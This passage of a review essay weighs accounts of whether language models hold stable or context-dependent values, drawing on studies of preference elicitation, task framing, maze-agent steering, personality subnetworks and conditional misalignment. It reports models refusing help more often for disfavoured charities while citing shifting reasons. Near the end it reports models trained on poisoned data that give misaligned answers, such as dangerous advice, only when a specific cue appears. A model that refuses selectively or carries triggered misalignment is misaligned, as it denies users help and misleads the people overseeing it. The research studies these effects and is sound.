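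Slama and colleagues then played a user who wanted advice on which of two recipients to support. The advice closely followed each model's own preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The researchers didn't tell the models to act on their preferences, but when asking for advice on pairs they acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to do so.

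The preferences also predicted refusals. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get a usable answer about each recipient, and all five models refused more often for recipients they preferred less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). In three of the models, the stated reason for refusing also changed. The need to stay neutral appeared in 27% to 30% of refusals involving the least preferred recipients, but in only 1% to 2% of those involving the most preferred, where the stated reason was nearly always that the choice was a personal one.

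Slama and colleagues found little evidence that preferences affected effort. They gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One did slightly worse, and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks that required tools, preferences had no detectable effect, but the experiment was too small to find a modest one. There may also have been little room for improvement. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that even a strong appeal for effort did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, apparently because models already do their best on them. This is why Zhou and Ackerman chose writing tasks.

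The results fit together if forced choices measure how a model evaluates outcomes when someone asks it to. Users who request donation advice or ask which painting to save are posing nearly the same question as a forced choice. Writing an essay on bike lanes does not require the model to evaluate pandas.

Games are an intermediate case, since a player both judges outcomes and acts on them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to survey answers to predict what models would do in the final round of several games, when there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would earn for itself. The errors about the partner's earnings and the environment varied with the game and the model.

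### What the gap favours

These findings count against the claim that the utility function fitted to forced choices drives everything a model does, but they do not rule out that some other single utility function does. A model whose only goal was to give users what they ask for would write a normal essay by default, write a more elaborate one when the user begged for it, and ignore the pandas. It would also give consistent answers when a user asked about its preferences. The findings are compatible with this version of the coherent-agent account, but in this version the fitted utilities describe the model's answers to one kind of request, not its goal.

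The contextual-values account explains the gap naturally. A question about two outcomes activates the model's ways of evaluating them, while a writing task activates whatever training has rewarded in writing. Developers reward models for following instructions and avoiding harm, but probably seldom for writing better because a sponsor has promised to save an animal. Shard theory could therefore have predicted that pleas for effort and harmful causes would affect the writing and that a promise to save pandas would not. But this explanation is easy to give once the results are known, and nobody derived the prediction from a record of training before the experiment.

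The other accounts fit these results about as well. On the pattern-matching account, a plea for an outstanding essay usually comes before a more ambitious essay in the training text, while a charity's name has little to do with the prose that follows. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect learned associations, not the pursuit of goals. On the persona account, the Assistant is a professional who does the same quality of work for every client, and we would expect the words "world-class" to have the effect they do if the prompt helps to choose the character.

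As a rough illustration, suppose four accounts each start with a probability of 25%: one utility function that drives all behaviour, contextual values, pattern matching and personas. Suppose also that the gap had a probability of 0.2 under the first and 0.7 under each of the others. Observing the gap then lowers the single utility function to about 9% and raises each of the other three to about 30%, so it doesn't help to choose between those three.

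## Experiments that change the task around a choice

Writing an essay for a charity's prize does not require a model to judge the charity. A closer test of contextual values would ask for the same judgement and change only the task around it. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) did this with five models in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. The models faced the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and also with no writing task.

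Experiments that change the task around a choice come closer than other behavioural experiments to varying what shard theory means by context. Training rewards a model for different things in different kinds of work, so changing the kind of work should change which shards are active. A paraphrase should matter less, because on Chan's account shards respond mostly to concepts and rarely to exact words. Mazeika and colleagues' coding prompt did not test the effect of changing the kind of work, because the choice was not part of the coding.

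### Country rankings in five tasks

Each prompt began with a line such as "You are writing a reddit post." A second line, after the two options, told the model to reason as part of that task. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens and then had to name one option. Trhlik and colleagues showed every pair of options in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made over 1.2 million choices in total.

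About half of these choices involved 15 countries. Four of the six questions had no factual answer. They asked which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. The other two asked which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy. For each question, Trhlik and colleagues compared a model's choices across every pair of tasks, excluding trials where its answer depended on the order of the options. With ten pairs of tasks and six questions, this gave 60 tests per model.

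On Llama 3.3 70B, they also measured the effect of rewording the lines that set the task and of changing the temperature.

| What changed | Significant tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Task context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Wording of the task lines | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

At a threshold of p < 0.05, about 5% of tests would be significant by chance, and changing the temperature produced no more significant results than that. If rewording had no effect either, three or more tests out of 30 would still be significant nearly one time in five, but 22 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce.

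Rewording did have some effect. In a separate test of each country's rank, 8.9% of comparisons between wordings showed a significant change, against 35.6% of comparisons between tasks. The effect of the task also persisted with the new wording (31 of 60 tests significant) and at lower temperatures (25 to 31). But Trhlik and colleagues tried only one new wording, on one model, and changes of form can still matter. In Wang and Zhang's voting game, most models reversed their choices between two wordings of the same rules.

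Another version allowed no reasoning and asked only for the name of the chosen option. The tasks then differed only in their opening line, and 41 of 60 tests were significant. The shifts were smaller than with reasoning but easier to detect, because the answers were more consistent. A single sentence about what the model is writing is enough to change its choices, even when it never writes that text.

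### Rankings and exchange rates between outcomes

For the other half of the choices, Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes adapted from Mazeika and colleagues' list. These covered sums of money, human lives in seven regions, animals, the powers of AI systems, the model's own survival, and world events. The researchers fitted a separate utility function for each task.

The broad order hardly changed. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.96, which by the formula given earlier means opposite orders on roughly 9% of pairs. Many outcomes still moved locally within that order. On average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly in at least one of the ten comparisons between tasks. The rate for a single comparison was 21.9%, which is more informative because each outcome had ten chances to count towards the 60.8%.

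Many of the changes in rank may be among near-ties. Fourteen of the 50 outcomes avert one death or add one healthy year of life in some region of the world, and a model that values the regions almost equally could easily reorder them. World events, which range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, changed rank in only 7% of comparisons.

The most striking number in the study concerns exchange rates, such as how much money is worth as much to a model as one life. For each pair of outcomes A and B, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in each task $c$, and then compared the largest result with the smallest:

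$$R_{AB} = \frac{\max_c\,\lvert \mu_{A,c}/\mu_{B,c}\rvert}{\min_c\,\lvert \mu_{A,c}/\mu_{B,c}\rvert}$$

The median of this ratio, averaged over the five models, was 2.47. Taken at face value, this means the typical exchange rate is about two and a half times as high in one task as in another.

Some of that comes from picking the extremes out of five tasks. The typical difference between two tasks was a factor of 1.55. The two figures describe the same amount of variation, because on a logarithmic scale the highest and lowest of five random values are on average about twice as far apart as two random values, and 1.55 squared is about 2.4.

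Utilities near zero also inflate the ratio. Trhlik and colleagues gave the outcome "no change" a utility of zero in every task. Suppose one outcome has a utility of 2 in both of two tasks, while another has 0.1 in the first task and 0.3 in the second. The second outcome has barely moved, but the exchange rate has changed threefold. This probably explains why a tenth of the pairs changed by a factor of 22 or more. When the researchers divided only by the utility of receiving $1 million or $100 million, which should be well away from zero, the average ratio fell to 1.92 or 2.09. (The absolute values in the formula hide some changes too, because an outcome that goes from slightly good to slightly bad can leave the ratio at 1.)

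Estimation error is harder to rule out. If the true exchange rates never changed but each estimate was typically off by a factor of 1.5, the median ratio would still be about 2.5. With errors of 10%, it would be about 1.25. Each outcome appeared in 980 votes per task, so errors as large as a factor of 1.5 seem unlikely for outcomes with utilities far from zero but quite possible for those with utilities close to it. Trhlik and colleagues report no baseline from within a single task, but they could get one by splitting a task's existing votes into several sets, fitting a utility function to each and calculating the same ratio.

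Another reason for caution is that Qwen3 30B's median ratio dropped from 2.33 to 1.36 when it answered without reasoning. Reasoning may give the task more opportunity to influence the choice, as Trhlik and colleagues believe, or it may just add random variation. For the rate between money and lives, the ratio was still 1.79 without reasoning. Some exchange rates probably do depend on the task, but 2.47 likely overstates how much a typical one does, and the evidence from ranks is firmer.

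### The structure of the shifts

An earlier audit of GPT-4o mini had found a bias in favour of rich northern countries. Compared with their own averages, all five of Trhlik and colleagues' models shifted towards the Global South in the vlog task and towards the Global North when there was no writing task. For any one task, five models would all shift the same way by chance about one time in 16. Some shifts were large. On the questions without factual answers, Llama 3.3 70B put northern countries an average of 2.7 places above southern ones with no writing task, but only 0.7 places above them in the vlog task. Rewording the task lines never changed this gap by more than a third of a place.

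When the prompt included no writing task, the models' reasoning was formal and hedged, as it was for a school essay. The utilities under this prompt were the second furthest from those under the other prompts, after Reddit's, so it was not a neutral midpoint. This fits the contextual-values account, on which every prompt activates some values and none reveals the model's values in general.

The shifts were larger on subjective questions, where no fact settles the answer. The gap between north and south varied across tasks by an average of 1.9 places on these questions and 0.4 on factual ones. The share of tests that were significant differed less, at 40% for subjective questions and 31% for factual ones.

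Trhlik and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model they tested, was the most sensitive, though the table shows that this depends on the measure. "Utility changes" are the share of comparisons in which an outcome's rank changed significantly, and the average shift is measured in places out of 50.

| Model | Subjective country tests | Factual country tests | Utility changes | Average shift | Median exchange-rate ratio |
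|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 40 | 5 of 20 | 12.0% | 2.7 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 of 40 | 5 of 20 | 17.4% | 1.5 | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 20 of 40 | 1 of 20 | 29.4% | 3.0 | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 14 of 40 | 6 of 20 | 17.6% | 2.9 | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 of 40 | 14 of 20 | 33.0% | 2.6 | 3.68 |

Claude's lead in the country tests comes entirely from the two factual questions. Six of those 14 results concern life expectancy, and they seem to rest on a single pair of countries. In the combined results for that question, 104 of the 105 pairs had one country that won every trial that did not depend on order, so the task could change only the choice between Saudi Arabia and the United States.

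In the utility experiment, Claude had the largest number of statistically significant changes, but its outcomes moved fewer places than those of three other models. Less noisy answers could explain this. Outcomes moved only a little more than half as far in the larger Llama model as in the smaller one, yet more of the movements were significant, presumably for that reason. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform them. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Stronger preferences within each task would make small differences between tasks easier to detect, so a model could become more coherent and seem more sensitive to context at the same time.

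### Shopping for treats and necessities

If a context activates a value, it should affect how a model weighs the features of its options as well as which option it picks. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested this with 12 models and 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a chef's knife. They started from a theory of human choice by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, in which the value of an option with quality $q$ and price $p$ is

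$$u = \alpha_Q\,q - \alpha_P\,p$$

People who see a purchase as a treat give more weight to quality ($\alpha_Q$), and people who see it as a practical errand give more weight to price ($\alpha_P$). This is close to a contextual-values account with two values.

The prompts suggested a treat or an errand by describing the user's situation. The user might have just earned a small reward or have no special reason to buy, and might be browsing staff picks or a list sorted by price. All 12 models chose the premium version more often when the prompt suggested a treat than when it suggested an errand, on average more than twice as often. People's choices move in the same direction, although Sun and colleagues relied on earlier human studies for this comparison and did not ask people the same questions.

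They then made small changes to the premium version's price and quality, and measured how much each change affected the gap between the two answers' scores. They could do this for ten of the models. People become less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality when they are buying a treat. Only 26% of the combinations of model and type of cue showed both changes, and 25% would show them by chance if each weight were equally likely to rise or fall.

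In most cases, then, the context pushed models towards the premium version without changing the relative weights of price and quality, which it does change in people. The push resembles the fixed bias $b_w$ in the rewording experiments, but it was smaller when the model already had a clear preference without any cue. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models sort purchases into categories and that a cue matters most when the category is unclear.

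This result counts against one version of contextual values, in which context increases the weight on a feature such as quality. It does not refute shard theory, because a shard could instead add a bid for the more luxurious option, and the theory does not specify what form bids take. The result also fits a model whose single aim is to give users what they want, since someone who mentions a reward they have just earned probably wants the better knife. In another test, the prompt began with eight other shopping problems, without answers. When all eight described treats instead of errands, the share of premium choices in a final problem with no cue rose from 49% to 74%. A model with that single aim might also respond this way, because eight treats suggest that the user wants the premium option.

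Sun and colleagues suggest that the frontier models in their sample may have been the most sensitive to context because they make inferences about the user, but they did not test this against other explanations. Sensitivity did not vary consistently with model size. Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B, while the two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones. Reasoning increased sensitivity in two of the four Qwen models and reduced it in none.

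### Choosing a hotel room for someone else

When a model acts for a user, information about that user should change its choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models book hotel rooms for a user who left every decision to them. The rooms differed in price, view, floor, minibar, cancellation terms and two other features. They used 240 choices to estimate how much each model would pay for each feature, by comparing the feature's weight with that of the price.

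Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay about HK$850 a night for access to the hotel club when it had no information about the user. Reusens and colleagues then added three earlier choices in which the user had taken the more expensive room, which multiplied the amount by 10 for Gemini, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 6.4 for Llama 3.3 70B. When the user was a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini always picked the cheapest room. When the user was on a business trip with all costs paid, it would pay over HK$92,000 for club access, though no room in the experiment cost more than HK$3,200.

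That last figure is 109 times the original one, a far larger change than the shifts between tasks in Trhlik and colleagues' study. If the company is paying, price hardly matters to the user, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. The increase therefore doesn't mean that Gemini had come to value hotel clubs much more. An assistant with one fixed goal, to book what the user would want, should behave in much the same way. Even a very large change in exchange rates is not, by itself, evidence that a model has several values.

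The inference was not always sensible. One clear example of the user choosing the cheaper room raised GPT-4o's valuation of every feature except the minibar. The effects of changing the prompt's form also varied. Gemini's valuations stayed fairly stable under paraphrase, while some of Llama's varied so widely that they turned negative. A longer description of the harbour view, with boats and sunsets, nearly doubled Gemini's valuation of it and more than quadrupled those of the other two models. But the longer description also gave more reason to value the view, so Reusens and colleagues changed the information as well as the form.

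### How the accounts fare

Random error around a stable preference does not explain these results, because it would not move five models in the same direction in the same task or make 12 models prefer premium products when the user is buying a treat. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* reports similar evidence from models playing assigned personas. Adding adjustable noise to the intended preferences predicted the models' choices less well than also letting the preferences differ from the intended ones.

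Noise varies with the task. Claude named the same country in both orders in 72% of Reddit trials, compared with 89% to 92% in the other tasks. Random error may therefore explain some of the unusual Reddit results, but not the common direction of the vlog results.

A fixed bias towards a letter or a position cannot explain the results either, because Trhlik and colleagues counted only country choices that stayed the same when the order changed. The bias could instead depend on context, favouring southern countries in vlogs and premium knives after a small reward. Such a bias would be hard to distinguish from a contextual value, as with the value-laden rewrites in Hwang and colleagues' study.

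The other accounts all predict the pattern. A model whose only goal is to write what its readers want would infer that people watching a vlog enjoy enthusiasm about Brazil or Kenya, and that newspaper readers expect something more conventional. Because facts limit what it could say about life expectancy, it would change those answers less than its answers about vibes. A more capable model might also infer more from the word "Reddit".

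On the pattern-matching account, the model copies the kind of text the task calls for, including the opinions that usually come with it. The style of the reasoning did change with the task. Contractions such as "don't" were five to ten times as common in the Reddit and vlog tasks as with no writing task, and the models announced a winner earlier in the news task than in any other task. On this account, associations in the training text would be weakest where the texts disagree, as they do about which people are cool, and models trained on much the same text would shift in the same direction.

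The persona account can explain the vlog result simply, because the task requires the model to write in the first person as whoever will deliver the script. Trhlik and colleagues chose tasks instead of personas because a task does not specify who the model should be. But a model could infer a likely author from the task, so the experiment does not rule out personas as an explanation.

Contextual values explain the pattern just as easily. Informal settings might activate an interest in novelty or a fondness for lesser-known places, and the effect would be largest where no factual knowledge favors a different choice.

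Even the strangest details fit more than one account. In the Reddit task, Claude ranked owing money and a crash in the American housing market higher than it did elsewhere. It may have been playing someone who cannot afford a house, writing for people who cannot, or continuing the sort of thing that such people post. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its estimate of what the user expects. They argue that their conclusion holds either way. It does for someone who wants to know whether a safety test in one setting applies to another, but settling the dispute about values requires separating the two kinds of change.

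### A control for inference about the reader

A model with one set of preferences could value a choice $a$ in task $c$ as follows:

$$V(a \mid c) = \sum_r P(r \mid c)\,u(a,r)$$

Here $r$ stands for what the reader wants, and $u$ is the same in every task. The task affects the choice only by changing the probability of each value of $r$. If the prompt states what the reader wants, those probabilities no longer depend on the task, so neither should the choice.

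The experiment should therefore change the task while keeping the stated reader and purpose the same. For example, every prompt could say that the text is a private exercise, that its only reader is an editor who wants the model's most considered judgement, and that the choice will decide where a grant goes. If the vlog still moved the model towards the Global South, inference about the reader would not explain the whole shift. Some of the shift should remain if the model is copying a register, playing a character or acting on contextual values. Distinguishing between those three explanations requires other evidence, such as experiments that intervene inside the network to steer the model's sensitivity to context.

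None of these studies includes this control. Reusens and colleagues did the reverse. They kept the task the same and changed the information the model had about the user, and its choices changed enormously. This makes inference a serious explanation for the other results, because models clearly use such information. The no-reasoning version of Trhlik and colleagues' experiment is a partial control, since the model produced no article or post for anyone to read. But the prompt still said that the model was writing one, so it could still have inferred an audience.

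A model might also ignore or disbelieve what the prompt says about the reader, as the models in Zhou and Ackerman's competitions may have disbelieved the sponsor. Researchers could check by asking the model, in each task, what the reader wants. If its answers were the same in every task and its choices still differed, the result would count strongly against an explanation based on the reader. If the differences in choice disappeared, the result would favour inference, but less decisively, because a sentence about a thoughtful editor is also part of the context and could activate the same careful values, or the same careful character, in all five tasks.

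## Evidence from training history and from inside the network

Shard theory allows answers to vary with context, and it also holds that past reinforcement decides which value is active in which context. It implies that researchers should be able to separately manipulate the parts of a network behind different values. Anyone who controls a model's training can test the claim about reinforcement, and anyone who can edit its internal activity can test the claim about separate parts.

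### Roger's objection and Turner's reply

Fabien Roger, commenting online on an account of shard theory, doubted that shards add much predictive power. Roger compared the theory with AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go partly by training a network to estimate how good each position is. Shard theory seemed to Roger to replace that network with a collection of shards. But Roger expected AlphaGo's network to be very context-dependent already, since neural networks often learn to respond to context. If so, describing a neural network as a collection of shards adds no predictions. Roger asked whether the theory was a readable description of any network or a claim about which kind of network training produces.

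Training rewarded AlphaGo only for winning, but the value of each move depends on the whole board position. A network's behavior can therefore depend on context throughout and still serve a single goal. Context dependence supports shard theory only if it follows the training history in a way that a single goal would not produce.

Another reader asked Turner for falsifiable predictions. Turner replied that the best way to falsify the theory was to disprove its assumptions, for example by showing that brains do not learn by reinforcement. Testing the theory by experiment was harder, Turner said, because a person's present shards should depend sensitively on past reinforcement. Turner accepted that the theory does not rule out wide ranges of values or actions, since many arrangements of values are possible given the right history.

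For people, this almost rules out testing the theory through behaviour, since nobody has a record of everything that ever rewarded someone. Developers can keep such a record for a model. They can also train copies of one network on different histories and compare the results, which is impossible with people.

### The maze-solving network

Turner and others first looked for shards in a small network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze, so reward reinforced both heading for the cheese and heading for the corner, without distinguishing between them. In new mazes, with the cheese placed anywhere, the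 network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split at some square. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, making more than a third fewer errors. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursued several goals and that the maze's layout affected which one.

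A single ranking could produce much of this pattern, just as someone who likes both coffee and cake might walk to whichever is nearer. Better evidence for shards is that the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after controlling for the number of steps. An agent that has to follow the corridors gains nothing from cheese being close by on the other side of a wall, but a circuit that responds to the sight of nearby cheese would still react to it.

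This was also the least stable of the findings. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 10,000 further runs, the straight-line distance from the square where the routes split did not predict behaviour in some versions of the statistical model. Someone who thinks the network has a single goal could also say that it estimates walking distance badly.

Mini and colleagues examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of them, the active spot followed the cheese. They then copied the activity of these 11 channels from one maze into another. This changed the network's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

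The researchers could also often send the network to a chosen part of the maze by setting the matching activation in channel 55, one activation out of 32,768, to a high value. This worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner, which suggests that the network still tended to head for the corner when the researchers moved the apparent cheese. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the 11 channels were not the whole mechanism.

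One reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese rather than just a belief about where the cheese is. This is a strong objection, because someone convinced that the coffee is upstairs will go upstairs whether they have one goal or many.

Another experiment came closer to editing a goal. The researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and called the difference in its activity the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector as the network moved through a maze, it ignored the cheese. Turner later made a second vector that drew the network towards the top-right corner, and found that the two could be combined to a limited but substantial degree. Shard theory predicts that goals can be manipulated separately in this way. However, subtracting the cheese vector may just stop the network from detecting the cheese, and a planner that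 maximised a fixed sum of closeness to the cheese and to the corner could respond to both edits in much the same way.

A follow-up, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, studied mazes with several things to collect. It found that the network chose its target mainly by marking regions of the maze, with strongly negative activity where something was left to collect, and had not developed specialised channels. A single map used for every target looks less like a set of shards than the 11 cheese channels did.

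The participant who disagreed with Turner about GPT-4 also thought that a stronger learning algorithm might remove the network's split behaviour. The participant suggested testing this with DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy using that model. The original network reached the cheese in about 69% of test mazes. The participant gave even odds that DreamerV3 would exceed 90% and a 20% chance that it would exceed 99%. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second. Neither reported running the experiment, and the bet appears unsettled.

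A score above 90% would have counted against the idea that a network acquires both goals whenever reward reinforces both. It would have shown little about language models, and Turner said that neither result would do much to support or weaken shard theory for those models.

### Predicting preferences from the training record

Mini and colleagues studied a network that someone else had trained, whereas Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 maze agents themselves and tried to predict what each would pursue. Each agent first learned to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and many then trained on a different object. Brown and Young tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with shapes and colours it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

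Earlier goals left traces that later training did not remove. To explain them, Brown and Young give each feature a weight and let an object's value be the sum of its features' weights. Training raises the weights of the current goal's features until the goal's value reaches a fixed level. If all features are equally easy to learn, each of the goal's two features gains

$$\Delta w = \frac{T - v}{2}$$

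where $v$ is the goal's value before training and $T$ is the level at which training stops changing it.

Suppose $T$ is 4 and all weights start at zero. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a weight of 2 each. A black cross is then already worth 2, so training on black crosses adds only 1 to "black" and 1 to "cross". The agent ends with weights of 2 for "red", 1 for "black" and 3 for "cross". It values a red cross at 5 and a black cross at 4, so under Brown and Young's choice rule it would choose the red one 73% of the time, even though it was trained on black crosses most recently. An agent trained in the reverse order would favour the black cross.

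The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others and training on one feature to change the value of another. It has 57 parameters, which all 298 agents share. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last round did clearly worse. A version that left out the order of the rounds did almost as well as the full model, so the order matters less than the example suggests.

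These results support an important part of shard theory, because past reinforcement predictably shaped what the agents pursued in situations that training had not covered. But the same agents also look coherent. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, Brown and Young fitted one score per object to some of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs.

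An agent can therefore get its values from its reinforcement history and still have one noisy ranking. The feature weights behave like shards whose bids have fixed strength, and such bids always add up to a ranking. The experiment was also unlikely to find anything else, because every test used the same sort of maze with two objects in it. It shows that reinforcement determines what an agent values, but not whether it also determines when each value is active.

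### One mechanism behind good and bad prompts

The most direct study of prompt sensitivity inside language models concerns simple tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at supplying antonyms was four times as high with some prompts as with others.

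The researchers looked at attention heads, which carry information from one word of the text to another. They translated each head's output into the words it most favours, and found that for some heads these words describe the task. For antonyms, they include "opposite" and "reverse". On average, 73% of the heads for a task appeared with both kinds of prompt. The criterion was loose, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words matched a list of descriptions in at least 10% of the prompts.

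Prompts that led to correct answers activated these heads more strongly. Yang and colleagues copied the heads' average activity from successful prompts into failed ones and amplified it, which fixed some of the failures. They also strengthened the heads for "Python" while the model was writing JavaScript, and a moderate boost made it switch to Python 90% of the time.

The model failed in two ways. Sometimes the signal for the task was too weak. When asked who made the Bluesmobile, the car in *The Blues Brothers*, the model might give the film's title instead of Dodge. At other times, a second task competed with the first. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and the Hwasong-6 missile with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile. The model answered "America" because the missile example suggests matching products to countries. In such prompts, the heads for the intended task were weaker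 and those for the competing task were stronger.

A weak task signal resembles one value expressed unevenly, as in the coherent-agent account, while a competing task resembles a second value taking over, as in shard theory. The study weakens the case for inferring several values from changing answers, because one mechanism running at different strengths produced large changes in performance. It also shows that tasks do compete. But finding an antonym is not acting on a value, and a pattern-matching theorist can accept all of these results as describing how a model recognises what kind of text to continue. Yang and colleagues are unsure whether their findings extend to tasks that a few words cannot describe, and acting on a value is probably one of those.

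### Steering how far context changes a moral judgement

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models moral dilemmas about breaking a rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. Other versions of the dilemmas spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, described the suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages became "your family". Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

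Models that kept firmly to the rules in the plain versions shifted their answers with context about as much as lenient models did. Huang's formula would lead us to expect context to tip only close decisions. This result is weak evidence against that idea, though a model that is firm on average may still be close to switching on many dilemmas.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Sauter and Schirmer then used a method much like the cheese vector. They subtracted the model's activity on the plain version of a dilemma from its activity on the altered version. They averaged the differences over 106 dilemmas, giving more weight to those in which the context had moved the model further towards breaking the rule. This produced a vector $s$ for each type of context. While the model read new dilemmas, they changed its internal activity $h$ to

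$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha s$$

and then restored its original overall size. Positive values of α enlarged the effect of context, and negative values reduced it to zero and then reversed it. The model lost between one and three percentage points on standard tests of ability.

The experiment shows that context affects the model's moral judgements through internal activity that researchers can turn up or down. It doesn't show how many values lie behind that activity. A model with a single set of values that gives weight to family should also change its answer when the hostages become relatives, as people did in Sauter and Schirmer's survey. Subtracting the vector may only remove the information that the hostages are relatives, just as subtracting the cheese vector may hide the cheese.

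Another difficulty is that the vector may partly represent a general readiness to break rules, because the weighting included only dilemmas in which the model moved towards breaking the rule. On the persona account, this readiness could be the trait of a more lenient character, while on the pattern-matching account it could mark the kind of story in which someone breaks a rule for a good reason.

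Evidence for several values would require comparing the vectors. If subtracting the emotional vector removed the effect of vivid suffering but left the effect of family ties intact, the two effects would at least have separate causes inside the network. Sauter and Schirmer's main experiments apply each vector only to its own type of context, so they don't test this.

### Personality subnetworks

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* that a trained model already contains a distinct subnetwork for each of many personalities. To find one, they run the model on a small set of texts typical of that personality and measure how active each input to each layer is. They then score every weight by multiplying its size by the activity of its input, keep the highest-scoring weights and set the rest to zero, without any further training.

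With 60% of the weights removed, the best method gave Llama 2 13B the intended Myers-Briggs personality type in 75% of cases. Myers-Briggs tests sort people by four either-or traits, such as introvert or extravert. The method also worked better than a written instruction at making the model favour wealth or power. On a test of power-seeking answers, the model scored 56.5% with the method and 41.0% with an instruction.

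These subnetworks overlap almost entirely, however. The masks that select them differ by only 1.34% on average between introverts and extraverts, and by 0.75% to 1.08% for the other three traits, so a small difference determines the result. Some neighbouring types were so similar inside the network that switching between them failed. A shard theorist could reply that a shard might be small.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether particular layers matter. Llama 3 8B normally answers as an extraverted, "judging" type (ENFJ), and their mask made it answer as an introverted, "perceiving" type (INFP). They then restored one layer's missing weights at a time. Restoring one component in layer 25 changed the scores for perceiving and judging from 15 and 4 to 9 and 10 and hardly affected the other traits, which is reasonable evidence that one trait can change largely independently of the others. Restoring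 one in layer 3 changed all four traits. It weakened even the two that the original and masked personalities share, so it seems to have disrupted the new profile in general rather than restored the old one.

The method for finding a personality subnetwork returns a mask for any collection of texts, whether or not the model ever uses those weights on their own, much like finding a ranking that explains a set of choices. The study would support shard theory only if the same weights mattered more when an ordinary prompt brought out the trait, and if past reinforcement explained why. It could give the most support to the persona account, because a mask and a prompt could be two ways of selecting the same character.

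### Training a disposition in one context

Unlike the language-model studies discussed so far, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) controlled what the model had learned in each context. The researchers built on an earlier finding, called emergent misalignment, that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also begin to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. They tested what happens when harmless training examples accompany the harmful ones.

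In their clearest experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which only the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. They then asked questions unrelated to recipes, with and without a mention of the sea. When 20% of the training recipes were for fish, the model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

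Other experiments trained models on insecure code mixed with or followed by helpful chat. The cue in these was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, asking the model to format its answer as a piece of Python text. In another version, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, and the cue was a mention of preparing a class. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

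| Model and training | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% helpful chat | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code and 10% helpful chat | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | near 0% | 0.41% |

GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time without a coding context and 65% with one, roughly a threefold increase. When the researchers mixed 10% helpful chat into the training data, the coding context raised the rate more than sixtyfold. The two comparisons may not use identical prompts, but the large difference suggests that training can determine how much a disposition depends on context, as well as which disposition a model has.

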